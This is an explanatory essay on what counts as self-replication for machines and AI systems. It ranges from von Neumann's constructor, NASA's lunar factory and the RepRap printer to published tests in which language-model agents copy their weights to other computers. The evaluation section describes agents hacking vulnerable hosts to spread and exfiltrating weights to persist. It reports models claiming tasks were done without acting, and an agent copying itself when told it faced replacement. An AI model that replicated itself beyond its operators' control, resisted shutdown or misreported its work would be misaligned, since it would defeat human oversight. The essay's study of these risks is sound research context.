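# Does an AI system that builds its own hardware replicate itself?

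## What self-replication means for a machine

A system replicates itself when it makes another system of its own kind, as bacteria and computer viruses do. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea of self-replicating machines to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over Descartes' view that animals are machines. A proper theory came only in the 1940s. In discussions of artificial intelligence today, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities mostly use "self-replication" to mean that a model sets up a running copy of itself on another computer, while engineers usually mean that a machine or a factory builds a second one.

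Many cases fall in between. Suppose an AI system runs a workshop, where it controls the machine tools and robot arms, orders the metal, and uses what it makes. It first builds a better cooling pump for its computers, then some replacement arms, and eventually a rack of new servers on which its own model starts to run. Building the pump is fairly clearly not self-replication, but the servers are a harder case. Someone who thinks of the AI as a file will say that the copying happened when the file moved, and that the workshop had little to do with it. Someone who thinks of it as a machine will say that the answer depends on where the chips came from.

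### Von Neumann's constructor

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann developed the theory and lectured on it in 1948 and 1949. After von Neumann's death, his editor, Arthur Burks, published the lectures and an unfinished manuscript as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann started from two seemingly obvious but contradictory observations. Living things make others like themselves, and over evolutionary time they have produced more elaborate ones. Machine tools make things simpler than themselves, apparently because a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it, plus rules for carrying out the work. By this reasoning, each generation of machines would have to be simpler than the one before.

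To see whether it was, he imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of part, among them rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, switches, and devices that weld two parts together or cut them apart. The machine catches parts as they drift by, works out what they are and joins them up. (Fuel and energy he set aside for later.) The machine has three working units and a description:

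- A, the constructor. Feed it a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and it builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- B, the copier. Feed it any description and it turns out duplicates.
- C, the controller. It switches on B and A in the right order, ties the products together and cuts them loose.
- φ(A + B + C), a description of all three units, recorded on a long chain of parts much like a punched tape.

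Write M for A + B + C. One round of replication then runs as follows:

1. At the start there is one machine with its description: M + φ(M).
2. C switches on B, which turns the one description into three: M + φ(M) + φ(M) + φ(M).
3. C switches on A, which builds a second machine and uses up one description in doing so: M + M + φ(M) + φ(M).
4. C ties one description to each machine and separates them: [M + φ(M)] and [M + φ(M)].

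In the lecture, B makes only two copies of the description. Burks pointed out in a note that this leaves the parent without one, and that making a third copy fixes this.

Without B, A can still read the description and build a second machine, but reading destroys the description, so M + φ(M) becomes M + M. Neither machine then has a description, so neither can build anything again. A constructor that can read the description without destroying it, as in von Neumann's later version, helps only a little. The parent can keep making daughters for as long as it lasts, but none of them can build another, so the population grows by one each round instead of doubling.

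Without the copier, A would have to build both the machine and its tape from a single plan, and that plan would have to contain a plan of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's later version places the machine on a grid of square cells. If the machine fits in a rectangle of α by β cells, its description needs one number for the state of each cell and six more for the rectangle's size and position. Punctuation follows each number, so the description takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. This is more than twice the area it describes, so no machine on the grid can hold its own plan inside itself.

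The copier avoids this because it never has to interpret what it copies. A unit of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length, mark by mark. The description therefore serves as instructions when A reads it and as data when B duplicates it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. They also note that biologists later found much the same arrangement in the cell, where ribosomes build proteins by reading genetic instructions and a different set of enzymes copies the DNA without interpreting it.

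Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine works from a description of itself stored on a tape, which doesn't change while the machine is being copied. He also considered a machine shop that could take any object, list its parts and connections, and make another. He thought that having the shop copy itself would be quite close to self-reproduction. His objection was that inspecting a working machine means prodding it, and the machine reacts, so the original changes during the copying.

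The constructor in this scheme can build anything that has a description, which is far more than replication requires. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a thing can reproduce without being a universal constructor. The paper also describes a computer implementation of the grid version, which Taylor and Dorin say was the first. It came about forty years after von Neumann's death stopped the work. It is still rather unclear how complicated a replicator must be, partly because the number of parts depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions. William Stevens has since designed a machine of 59,504 parts, more than four-fifths of them memory, that can build its own replica in a simulation with moving parts and conservation of matter.

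If the description in this design also covers any other object D, the machine will make D as well as a copy of itself: M + φ(M + D) yields M + D + φ(M + D). A self-replicating machine can therefore also make cooling pumps, but being able to make pumps, in any number, doesn't imply that a machine can make itself.

### What "itself" covers in an AI system

An AI system is harder to identify than the machine in von Neumann's container, which is a physical object one can point at. The system consists of a trained model, the software that runs it, and the hardware it runs on. The model weights are the learned numbers that define the model, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a single set of weights can have thousands of instances at once.

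An AI's weights are only partly like φ. A copying program duplicates the numbers without interpreting them, and a computer later reads the same numbers to produce behaviour. But φ(M) is a plan of the machine that reads it, and the weights don't describe the computer that runs them. They may encode a lot of knowledge about how people make computers, but no constructor can use the weight file as a blueprint for a server. When a model sets up an instance on a second computer (software replication), the hardware is already built and working before the weights are copied to it.

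On the widest definition, a model that copies its own weights replicates itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Weights qualify, and so does a page on a photocopier. The entry adds that genes are not so different, since they are copied only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery that people tend to forget about. Most people would still want to distinguish the page from the gene, and one way is to ask how much each contributes to its own copying. Tim Taylor's 1999 doctoral thesis, which Freitas and Merkle summarise, proposed two scales for this. One runs from procedures written out in the thing itself to procedures implicit in the laws of its surroundings, and the other runs from unaided to assisted reproduction. A model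 that finds a server and installs its own weights there is much closer to the unaided end of the second scale than the photocopied page is, even though the weights are as passive as the page.

It is also unclear whether a copied model is a new individual or the same one in a second place. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, set out five things a model's "I" could refer to: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each implies a different test of whether two models are the same individual. If the AI is its weights, the new rack in the workshop holds the same individual as the old rack, but if it is a running instance, the new rack holds a different one. If the AI is a goal, a model that shares none of its weights would also count as the AI if the AI trained it to pursue that goal.

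Asking the model does not settle the matter, because its answer seems to depend on the training text rather than on any fact about the machines. Hao and Ho trained versions of five openly available models, each version on plain statements of one of these identities. They then told each version about a second deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. Before the training, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Versions trained to identify with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, and versions trained to identify with their instance never did.

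Hardware gives no firmer boundary. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper on how to count the individuals in a language model, discusses the view that the individual is a particular piece of hardware running the model. But one conversation may be spread over several machines. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds the converse problem that one running process, possibly distributed over several racks or data centres, can serve many users at once. So we can't count AIs by counting racks. The workshop's new servers could host a second, separate deployment or join the pool that runs the existing one. If they join the pool, the AI has grown, but it is hard to identify anything that has replicated.

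Growth of that kind, like the pump and the robot arms, is manufacture for own use. The AI system makes parts, machines or computers that it will use, but does not copy itself. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, imagine a space probe that carries a 3D printer and makes its own spare parts, or a larger aperture for its telescope when it needs a sharper view. In their notation, an instruction plus a machine gives another machine, I_b + M_a → M_b, and for the telescope part M_b is nothing like M_a. They treat a probe that builds replicas of itself for further stars as a separate and more capable type. That would be physical replication, in which a machine or factory makes another that can do the same in turn. By von Neumann's argument, the replica must also receive the instructions, which the formula does not show.

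### Closure and imported parts

Taylor and Dorin say that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copies always come from a structure and a suitable environment acting together. Systems differ in how much the structure contributes. Engineers call this closure, meaning the share of the parts, materials, energy and instructions needed to make a copy that the system supplies itself.

Freitas and Merkle test for parts closure by imagining the whole factory in pieces and asking whether the factory could make every piece. They then ask the same about matter, energy and information, where information includes the ability to direct the work. Taylor and Dorin distinguish production closure, where the machine can construct all of its components, from material closure, where it can gather all of the raw materials from its surroundings. A workshop that machines every part of itself from steel it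 has bought would have the first but not the second. Parts closure also depends on quantity and speed, since a factory might be able to make every part but make too few of them, or make them too slowly to be of use. Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to open new gaps, because that machine has parts of its own that the factory must be able to make.

It is easy to confuse closure for a plant's product with closure for the plant itself. Freitas and Merkle mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and sent out finished cars, making nearly every part itself. That is an impressive degree of closure for cars, but the complex did not build other complexes like it.

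A system that makes only some of its own parts must import the rest. Engineers sometimes call these imports "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans have to eat because, unlike most other vertebrates, they cannot make it. Nearly everyone lists microchips first. Freitas and Merkle roughly estimate that a chip-making machine of several tons weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it, so it makes sense to ship chips to a factory on the Moon and make the heavy parts there.

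A closure figure for an AI system means little unless the reader knows whether it includes the processors. Designers often state closure by weight, and chips weigh so little that a factory could make 96% of its own mass while importing all of its computing hardware. That figure may fairly describe how close a digging or welding machine is to independence, but an AI system runs on the imported chips.

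The figure also depends on the list of parts one starts from, a trap that von Neumann saw early. If the parts are defined as large enough, the problem disappears because they already do what one wanted to explain. Participants in a NASA study illustrated this with a robot that "makes" a duplicate just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot, an example that Freitas and Merkle repeat. Software replication is uncomfortably close to this, with the weights as the fuse and someone else's data centre as the finished robot. The best reply is probably that many data centres already exist, and that viruses also rely on an environment full of ready-made hosts to spread. Freitas and Merkle themselves count computer viruses as self-replicating. But this reply only supports the claim that the AI can spread, not the claim that it can make what it runs on.

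Human involvement makes self-replication harder to classify. Under information closure, a lunar factory supervised from Earth is only partly closed. Yet Freitas and Merkle also hold that an economy producing all of its own structure is properly called self-replicating, whether humans operate it or it runs by itself. Samuel Butler made a similar argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The analogy works well for human labour but less well for control, because people can decide not to build the next machine, while bees make no such decision about clover. It seems better to consider who controls the system separately from how much of itself it makes.

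### Kinds of replicator

Von Neumann suggested requiring that a self-reproducing thing can also undergo mutations that its offspring inherit. This would exclude crystals, which reproduce under a naive definition because they grow more crystal. His own design meets the requirement. If a random change falls in the stretch of tape that describes the by-product D, the offspring still replicate properly and make a slightly different D from then on. A change in the stretch that describes A, B or C makes the offspring sterile, and a change to the controller itself usually stops the machine from reproducing properly.

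Some later writers built on this, following the computer scientist Moshe Sipper, by using "replication" for making exact duplicates to a fixed plan and "reproduction" for copying with variation, which can lead to evolution. Freitas and Merkle adopt the distinction partly for safety, because they think engineers can make replicators inherently safe but probably can't do the same for most artificial reproducers. Taylor and Dorin use the two words as synonyms, because other authors' definitions conflict, and instead sort the machines into three types. A standard-replicator builds a faithful copy of itself, an evo-replicator can also evolve, and a maker-replicator produces other goods besides copies. People who design maker-replicators generally want no evolution, since owners may lose control of a factory that changes from one generation to the next. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial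 life*, use the same three types. The types overlap, and von Neumann's machine belongs to all three.

An AI system that could rebuild itself would fit these types poorly. It would have little reason to keep making an outdated computer, and if it also trained a new model to run on the new machine, the result would differ from its parent by design, which is neither exact duplication nor random mutation. The looser wording in IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines* is more useful here because it requires only functional copies, meaning the new system has to do what the old one did, including make another. The workshop as described so far does not meet even that standard, because it makes goods, including some computers, but has never made another workshop.

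Because "self-replication" bundles so much together, a case is easier to judge by way of four narrower questions:

1. What does the process copy? A model that sends its weights to a rented server copies a file and no hardware.
2. Can the product make more of its kind? A 3D printer that prints a bracket for its own frame has made a bracket, and brackets don't print.
3. What comes from outside? A workshop may cut and fold every panel of a server and still buy the processor.
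4. Who decides to make another? A factory may build its twin because the owner ordered one or because its own control software scheduled it, with the same machines doing the work either way.

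## Language models that copy themselves to another computer

Most headlines about self-replicating AI are about software replication by language models. Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities have studied it since 2023. They worry that a developer can't easily find or switch off a copy running on a machine the developer doesn't know about. Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication among the few things no AI system should do.

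### What evaluators count as a copy

Two papers from Fudan University in Shanghai define self-replication most explicitly. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) counted a trial as a success if a running AI system, with no human help, created another that had the same functionality, stayed alive and was separate from the first. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), added that the copy must run on "a target device which it has access to". They define an AI system as a model's weights plus its scaffolding, the program that lets the model issue commands to a computer and read the results. Both parts must be running and answering requests at the end, and the copy must keep running if somebody shuts the original down.

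Pan and colleagues insist that a copy have "the same functionality" as the original because earlier tests did not require this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had asked agents to install GPT-J, an older open model, on a rented server. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar tasks with a small model called Mistral 7B. Pan and colleagues object that a model installed this way could not install anything itself, whereas an exact copy of a system that has just replicated can probably do it again.

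The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework reports, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, define self-replication as a system deploying its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines. The runtime environment is the supporting software that a program needs to run, installed on an existing computer.

In 2023 METR proposed its own, broader concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Pan and colleagues quote as the capacity to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". An agent of this kind makes money, spends it on more computing power, installs its own weights and scaffolding there, and changes its approach when something fails. It need not have stolen its weights or escaped from its developer. This definition comes about as close to hardware as any of them, but the agent buys or rents the hardware rather than building it.

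*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, concerns whether an AI system can make copies of itself that go on to spread online. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 instead describes self-replication as models creating new copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". In almost every experiment so far, a researcher began by telling the model to replicate, so that condition would exclude them. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the same ability, adds a different requirement, that the replication persist and work in different computing contexts.

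### The Fudan experiments

For the first study, Pan and colleagues built agents on two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. An agent that calls a model on OpenAI's servers can copy only its scaffolding, not the model, so if OpenAI switched the model off, both the original and the copy would stop working. In each agent's ten trials, the researchers told it to replicate itself on the local device, gave it no steps to follow, and did not intervene.

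The Llama agent succeeded in five trials and the Qwen agent in nine, and neither ever refused. In three of its trials, the Llama agent did not identify what replication required. For instance, it missed that the copy needed a running model as well as a running agent program, or it started a dummy server in place of the model. One failed trial ended when the agent identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

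The qualification "on the local device" means that the copy ran on the same computer as the original. The group had first tried two networked computers, using compressed versions of the models, and a working copy did start on the second one. They then moved to a single isolated machine for safety, where they measured the rates of 50% and 90%.

The follow-up tested 32 models with about 1 billion to 123 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), again with ten trials each. This time the target was a container, a walled-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent had to log in with credentials the researchers supplied, transfer its files, notice which supporting programs were missing, and start both the model and the scaffolding. Models above 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones forty minutes. A trial counted as a success if the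 model and scaffolding were both running in the container at the end and the copy replied to a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine in some places. Mistral Large and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in 70% of trials. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which runs on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models' abilities, tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

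OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that models stronger by most measures failed at simpler tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that those testers had not elicited their models' full abilities. The Fudan scaffolding makes the model list what it still lacks and plan three steps ahead each time it acts. This explanation seems plausible but is hard to check, because the companies published little about their own scaffolding. The tasks also differed, since the Fudan agents had login credentials in their instructions, and using a login is easier than bypassing one.

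Pan and colleagues distinguish three levels of separation between a copy and the original. With process independence, the copy runs as its own program, so stopping the original does not stop it. With software independence, the copy uses its own installed packages, and with hardware independence, it runs on different hardware. Apart from the early run on two computers, the 2024 trials clearly reached only process independence. In the follow-up, the copy's container had its own software and one of the server's eight graphics processors, while the original had the other seven. Because they shared the server, unplugging it would have stopped both.

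"Hardware independence" is a poor term for deciding whether a system that builds machines replicates itself. A copy that runs in a data centre on another continent is fully hardware-independent of its original, but it depends on that data centre for every calculation, and neither the copy nor the original helped build the data centre.

### RepliBench's four abilities

The Fudan agents started with two things that a runaway model would have to get for itself, namely its own weights and a computer to run them on. AISI included both in RepliBench, which divides autonomous replication into four abilities:

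- obtaining the model's weights from wherever the developer keeps them
- obtaining resources, either money or computing power
- replicating onto the new computers
- persisting there, without coming back under human control

AISI wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these and ran seven leading models on them in a closed environment, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. One family tests whether an agent can deploy a copy of itself across a network and whether the copy can then do the same. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring was generous, since a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts worked.

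The models were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing and renting a suitable server. All of them failed the identity check that financial services require. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would last. Some of the low scores may not be due to inability. AISI saw some models report tasks as finished without taking any action, and others refuse to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

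AISI tests the components of replication separately. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to do them in sequence, unnoticed, while people try to stop it.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models AISI had tested by summer 2025. Models were still weaker at the later stages, replicating and persisting. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It also cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

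### Results from 2026

That judgement is now a year old, and agents in newer experiments have carried out the steps in sequence. In a Palisade Research study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents had to break into deliberately vulnerable computers on a test network and start a working copy there. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6–19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, compared with 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5 in the previous generation.

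The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so in these trials they installed Qwen's. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 produced a Qwen system rather than a copy of itself, which falls short of the Fudan requirement of the same functionality. The next generation would also proceed at Qwen's success rate, not Opus's. Still, Air and colleagues report that a successful replica can repeat the process against a new target, which GPT-J could not do in METR's task.

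A population of copies can grow even if most attempts at copying fail, because growth depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a copy makes n attempts, it leaves np successors on average, and the population grows when np is above 1. At a success rate of 33% per attempt, a copy needs four attempts to exceed that threshold, and at 6% it needs seventeen. This assumes that equally vulnerable computers do not run out and that nobody starts patching them after the first break-in. Real networks would probably violate both assumptions.

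The most recent results concern much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread across household devices. One experiment tested only whether such devices can run a useful model. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, ten thousand tokens of planning and commands would take about seven hours.

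In a separate experiment, the researchers placed an AI-driven program on one of eight simulated devices and gave it the task of reaching the others, copying itself to each and setting up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the small models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

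Strong models can now carry out the whole process of copying themselves to another computer, often reliably, on networks that researchers have prepared for them. Models small enough for cheap devices cannot yet complete the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expected these smaller models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but expected a population of them to spread slowly even then, with a doubling time of days. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

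### The comparison with computer viruses

Viruses and worms have copied themselves between computers for decades without any machine learning, which raises the question of what a language model adds. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat in Anthropic's warning "less novel than it seems". People who compare the programs to viruses and worms often add that the experiments were easy. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating-system project Rocky Linux, as saying the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer complained that Anthropic's own testing software launched the programs, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

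Much of this complaint is right, and the researchers concede some of it. Saxton reports that they describe the spreading results as an upper bound because of the missing password. The early Fudan trials were easier still, with the credentials supplied and the copy running on the same machine as the original. Part of the complaint doesn't apply to Palisade's experiment, where the agents had to find their own way in, but the researchers had chosen computers with known kinds of weakness.

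The usual reply is that a model can work out what to do where a fixed program would fail because its author's assumptions don't hold. Pan and colleagues compare a self-replicating AI to "the classic computer virus, but far more intelligent". Some evidence supports this. When the Fudan group removed essential software, blocked network connections or left too little storage on the target, the one agent they tested still succeeded in some runs in each case. Hardly any two runs followed the same sequence of actions, even when the system was the same. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Researchers have also begun to combine viruses with AI models. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports on a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs AI models on the processors of infected computers and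 uses them to work out how to infect more.

Language models are more adaptable than traditional viruses but much larger. A traditional virus may take up a few kilobytes and run on almost any computer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen2.5 72B take up about 145 gigabytes and need several expensive processors. Models small enough for ordinary devices are less dependable. When Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap home computer and gave it three devices to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

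The reply seems strong as an argument about danger. It is a much weaker argument that a language model copying itself replicates more fully than a virus does, because adapting to an unfamiliar computer is quite different from making one.

### The four questions for a copied model

The process copies a set of files and the running programs that those files make possible. In the full Fudan sense, this means the weights and the scaffolding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also set tasks in which a model writes a small program that spreads from machine to machine and calls a language model over the internet for help. In these tasks, the program replicates while the language model stays in its data centre, and the company that hosts the model can stop every copy of the program at once.

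A copy can itself replicate, at least sometimes. In one Fudan scenario the researchers told the agent to replicate and to tell its copy to do the same, and both models had successful runs. The original did not tell the copy to pass the order on, so the line would have ended with the copy's own copy. Palisade's agents copied their prompt along with everything else, so each replica received the same task as its parent. Von Neumann's machine needed the copier for much the same reason, to give each new machine its instructions.

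In nearly all of these experiments, a person decided that the model should copy itself. Pan and colleagues describe one exception. An agent read that its operators would shut it down and replace it with a newer version, and it copied itself to another server without being told to replicate. But the agent had also read that the shutdown was because of the risk of self-replication, and its instructions were to keep the system running continuously during the upgrade. Copying itself was an obvious way to comply, so the case is weak evidence that models replicate unprompted.

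In these experiments, the processors, memory, electricity, network cables and building all come from outside, so closure measured by hardware is zero. None of the evaluators treats this as a shortcoming, because they are concerned with whether people could still find and stop the copies, and who built the computer makes little difference to that. Their definitions therefore don't mention manufacture. Under the Fudan wording, a model replicates fully when it copies itself to a rented server, but building a new server and leaving it switched off doesn't count as replication.

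## The 1980 lunar factory study and the RepRap printer

Tests of software replication start with a working computer, but engineers who design self-replicating machines have to account for the hardware. Two projects have published detailed figures for it. In 1980 a NASA team designed a self-replicating lunar factory, which nobody built. RepRap is a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, and thousands of people have built one.

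### The lunar factory

The case for the factory rested mostly on a calculation from 1979, when a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of landed equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that built more factories first would need less than 20. The next year, NASA ran a ten-week summer study on space automation. Its leaders planned to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, joined in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants broke away to form their own team. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA never funded the plan.

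The team produced two designs, which appear in the study's report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. In one, each factory builds three replicas and then switches to making goods, so three generations give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The other design starts as a 100-ton "seed" that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across and grows outwards. It has eight subsystems:

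| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots fix their position | 1,000 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor | 12,000 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and tow other machines | 4,400 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from the soil | 15,300–76,400 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts and finishes them by laser | 137–20,400 |
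| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6,083–7,150 |
| Central computer | Schedules and controls the work | 2,200 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22,000 |

The team chose the 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon. It also assumed a replication time of one year. The masses are the team's estimates, which it called crude, of the machinery needed to make 100 tons of the factory's own components in a working year. They add up to between 63 and 146 tons. These totals exclude electronics, which the list puts at 3,000 kilograms in brackets, and the chapter refers the reader to a separate paper for how the factory would make them.

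The seed would spend its first working year unpacking and laying its floor. (A working year takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night.) If each factory then builds one more every working year, the number of factories N after T working years follows T = 1 + log₂ N, which gives 512 factories after ten. The team also considered having all the existing factories work together on the next one. N factories would then build the next in 1/N of a working year, so T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and the doubling time drops to about 0.7 working years. After 18 working years, the factories would make nearly 4 billion tons a year, which the team compared to the industrial output of all humanity. With plain doubling, they would make 13 million tons, about 280 times less.

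The team's definitions may be more useful today than its numbers. It distinguished five things a machine can do:

- production, in which it makes useful goods and stays the same itself
- replication, in which it makes a complete physical copy of itself
- growth, in which it adds to its own mass but keeps its design
- evolution, in which it adds, removes or changes some of its own subunits and becomes more complex
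- repair, in which it rebuilds or replaces subunits without growing or becoming more complex

By these definitions, the AI-run workshop would be repairing itself when it replaced a worn robot arm, evolving when it fitted a more complex cooling pump, and growing when it added servers. The lunar seed would mostly grow, but it could also build new seeds and send them elsewhere.

The team also wanted proof that a copy could make further copies. In a laboratory demonstration, a robot arm would assemble a second arm from supplied parts, copy its own program into it and switch it on. The second arm would then have to build a third, a step the team called the Fertility Test. In later phases, the robots would have to work from metal bars and sheets instead of ready-made parts, and finally from ore and soil.

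### How the team estimated closure

The team's numerical estimate of closure concerns chemical elements. For each element n, it calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of factory:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

Here O_n is the element's share of the factory's mass, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the efficiency of extraction, which the team set at 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that was 0.1% copper would need about 75 kilograms. The factory can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the total it needs is the largest amount needed for any one element. If it processes less soil than this, it runs short of the scarce elements, and its closure is the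 share of its mass that it can still supply.

Full closure took 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses, and 45 kilograms with 18 elements chosen for the Moon. But 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for more than 90% closure in every case the team examined. Since the last few per cent required between ten and a thousand times as much soil, the team thought importing 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper.

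This is decent evidence that lunar soil contains the right ingredients, but not that the factory could turn them into every part it needs. On that question, the team had only a theoretical argument that a machine added to make a missing part can itself need new parts. If each part requires m new parts on average, a list of N parts grows to N/(1 − m) when m is below 1, and grows without end otherwise. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, and at m = 0.99 it becomes a hundred times as long. The team gave no value for m, and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

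The study also mentions closure of 90–96%, but that range comes from earlier designs for space manufacturing systems that did not replicate themselves. The missing 4–10% might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### RepRap

RepRap is small enough to carry, and its designers never intended it to work without people. Adrian Bowyer of Bath University started the project, and *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the first two versions. The printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers. A commercial printer made the plastic parts of the first production machine in 2007. The following year, that machine printed the parts for a second, which worked just as well and began by printing a belt tensioner for itself. Printing one part is a start on the Fertility Test, but it is far short of producing a third printer.

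The printer makes 48% of its own parts by number, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73% of all the parts, so including them reduces the share to 13%. Jones and colleagues point out that builders could glue the printer together instead, which would raise the share of all parts to nearly 48% even though the printer would do hardly any more work.

The printed parts also make up a small share of the printer's mass. In the second version, which weighs 7 kilograms, they have a volume of 1,110 millilitres. The plastic weighs about 1.2 grams per millilitre, so they account for at most about a fifth of the mass. The same estimate gives about a tenth for the 14-kilogram first version. Jones and colleagues put the cost of materials for the second version at €350 but do not divide it between printed and bought parts. The printed share is probably small, since plastic is cheap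 compared with motors and electronics.

The builder buys those motors and electronics, along with steel rods, belts, a fibreboard base and a power supply, which can come from an old computer. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the project, Sells (2009) projected that a revised design could raise the printed share of parts, by number, to 67%. Three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could raise it to 94%. Sells expected that the printer would be unable until the far future to make its motors, cable, heating element and some of its electronics, parts it needs to move, melt plastic and follow instructions.

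People assemble every RepRap and adjust it with callipers that the printer doesn't make. Bowyer planned it this way, modelling the relationship on Butler's clover and bumblebee. The printer is good at making accurate parts, people are good at assembling them, and the printer makes household goods for people in return. Jones and colleagues therefore call it an "assisted" replicator. An "autotrophic" replicator would copy itself from raw materials without help, and nobody had built one when they wrote.

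There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 4,500 derived machines two and a half years later, a doubling every three months. But Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of these were made by another RepRap, because companies were also selling similar printers made by other methods. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), written by one of the early builders, argues that "replication" was the wrong idea from the start, because hardly any owners print other printers and a mass-produced one costs less. The RepRap website still describes the printer as "humanity's first general-purpose self-replicating manufacturing machine". Whether a RepRap is copied depends on its owner, and most owners seem to have wanted a printer for other things.

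### Measures of the degree of self-replication

A percentage of parts leaves out how hard the bought parts were to make. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, suggests a ratio instead:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its input parts

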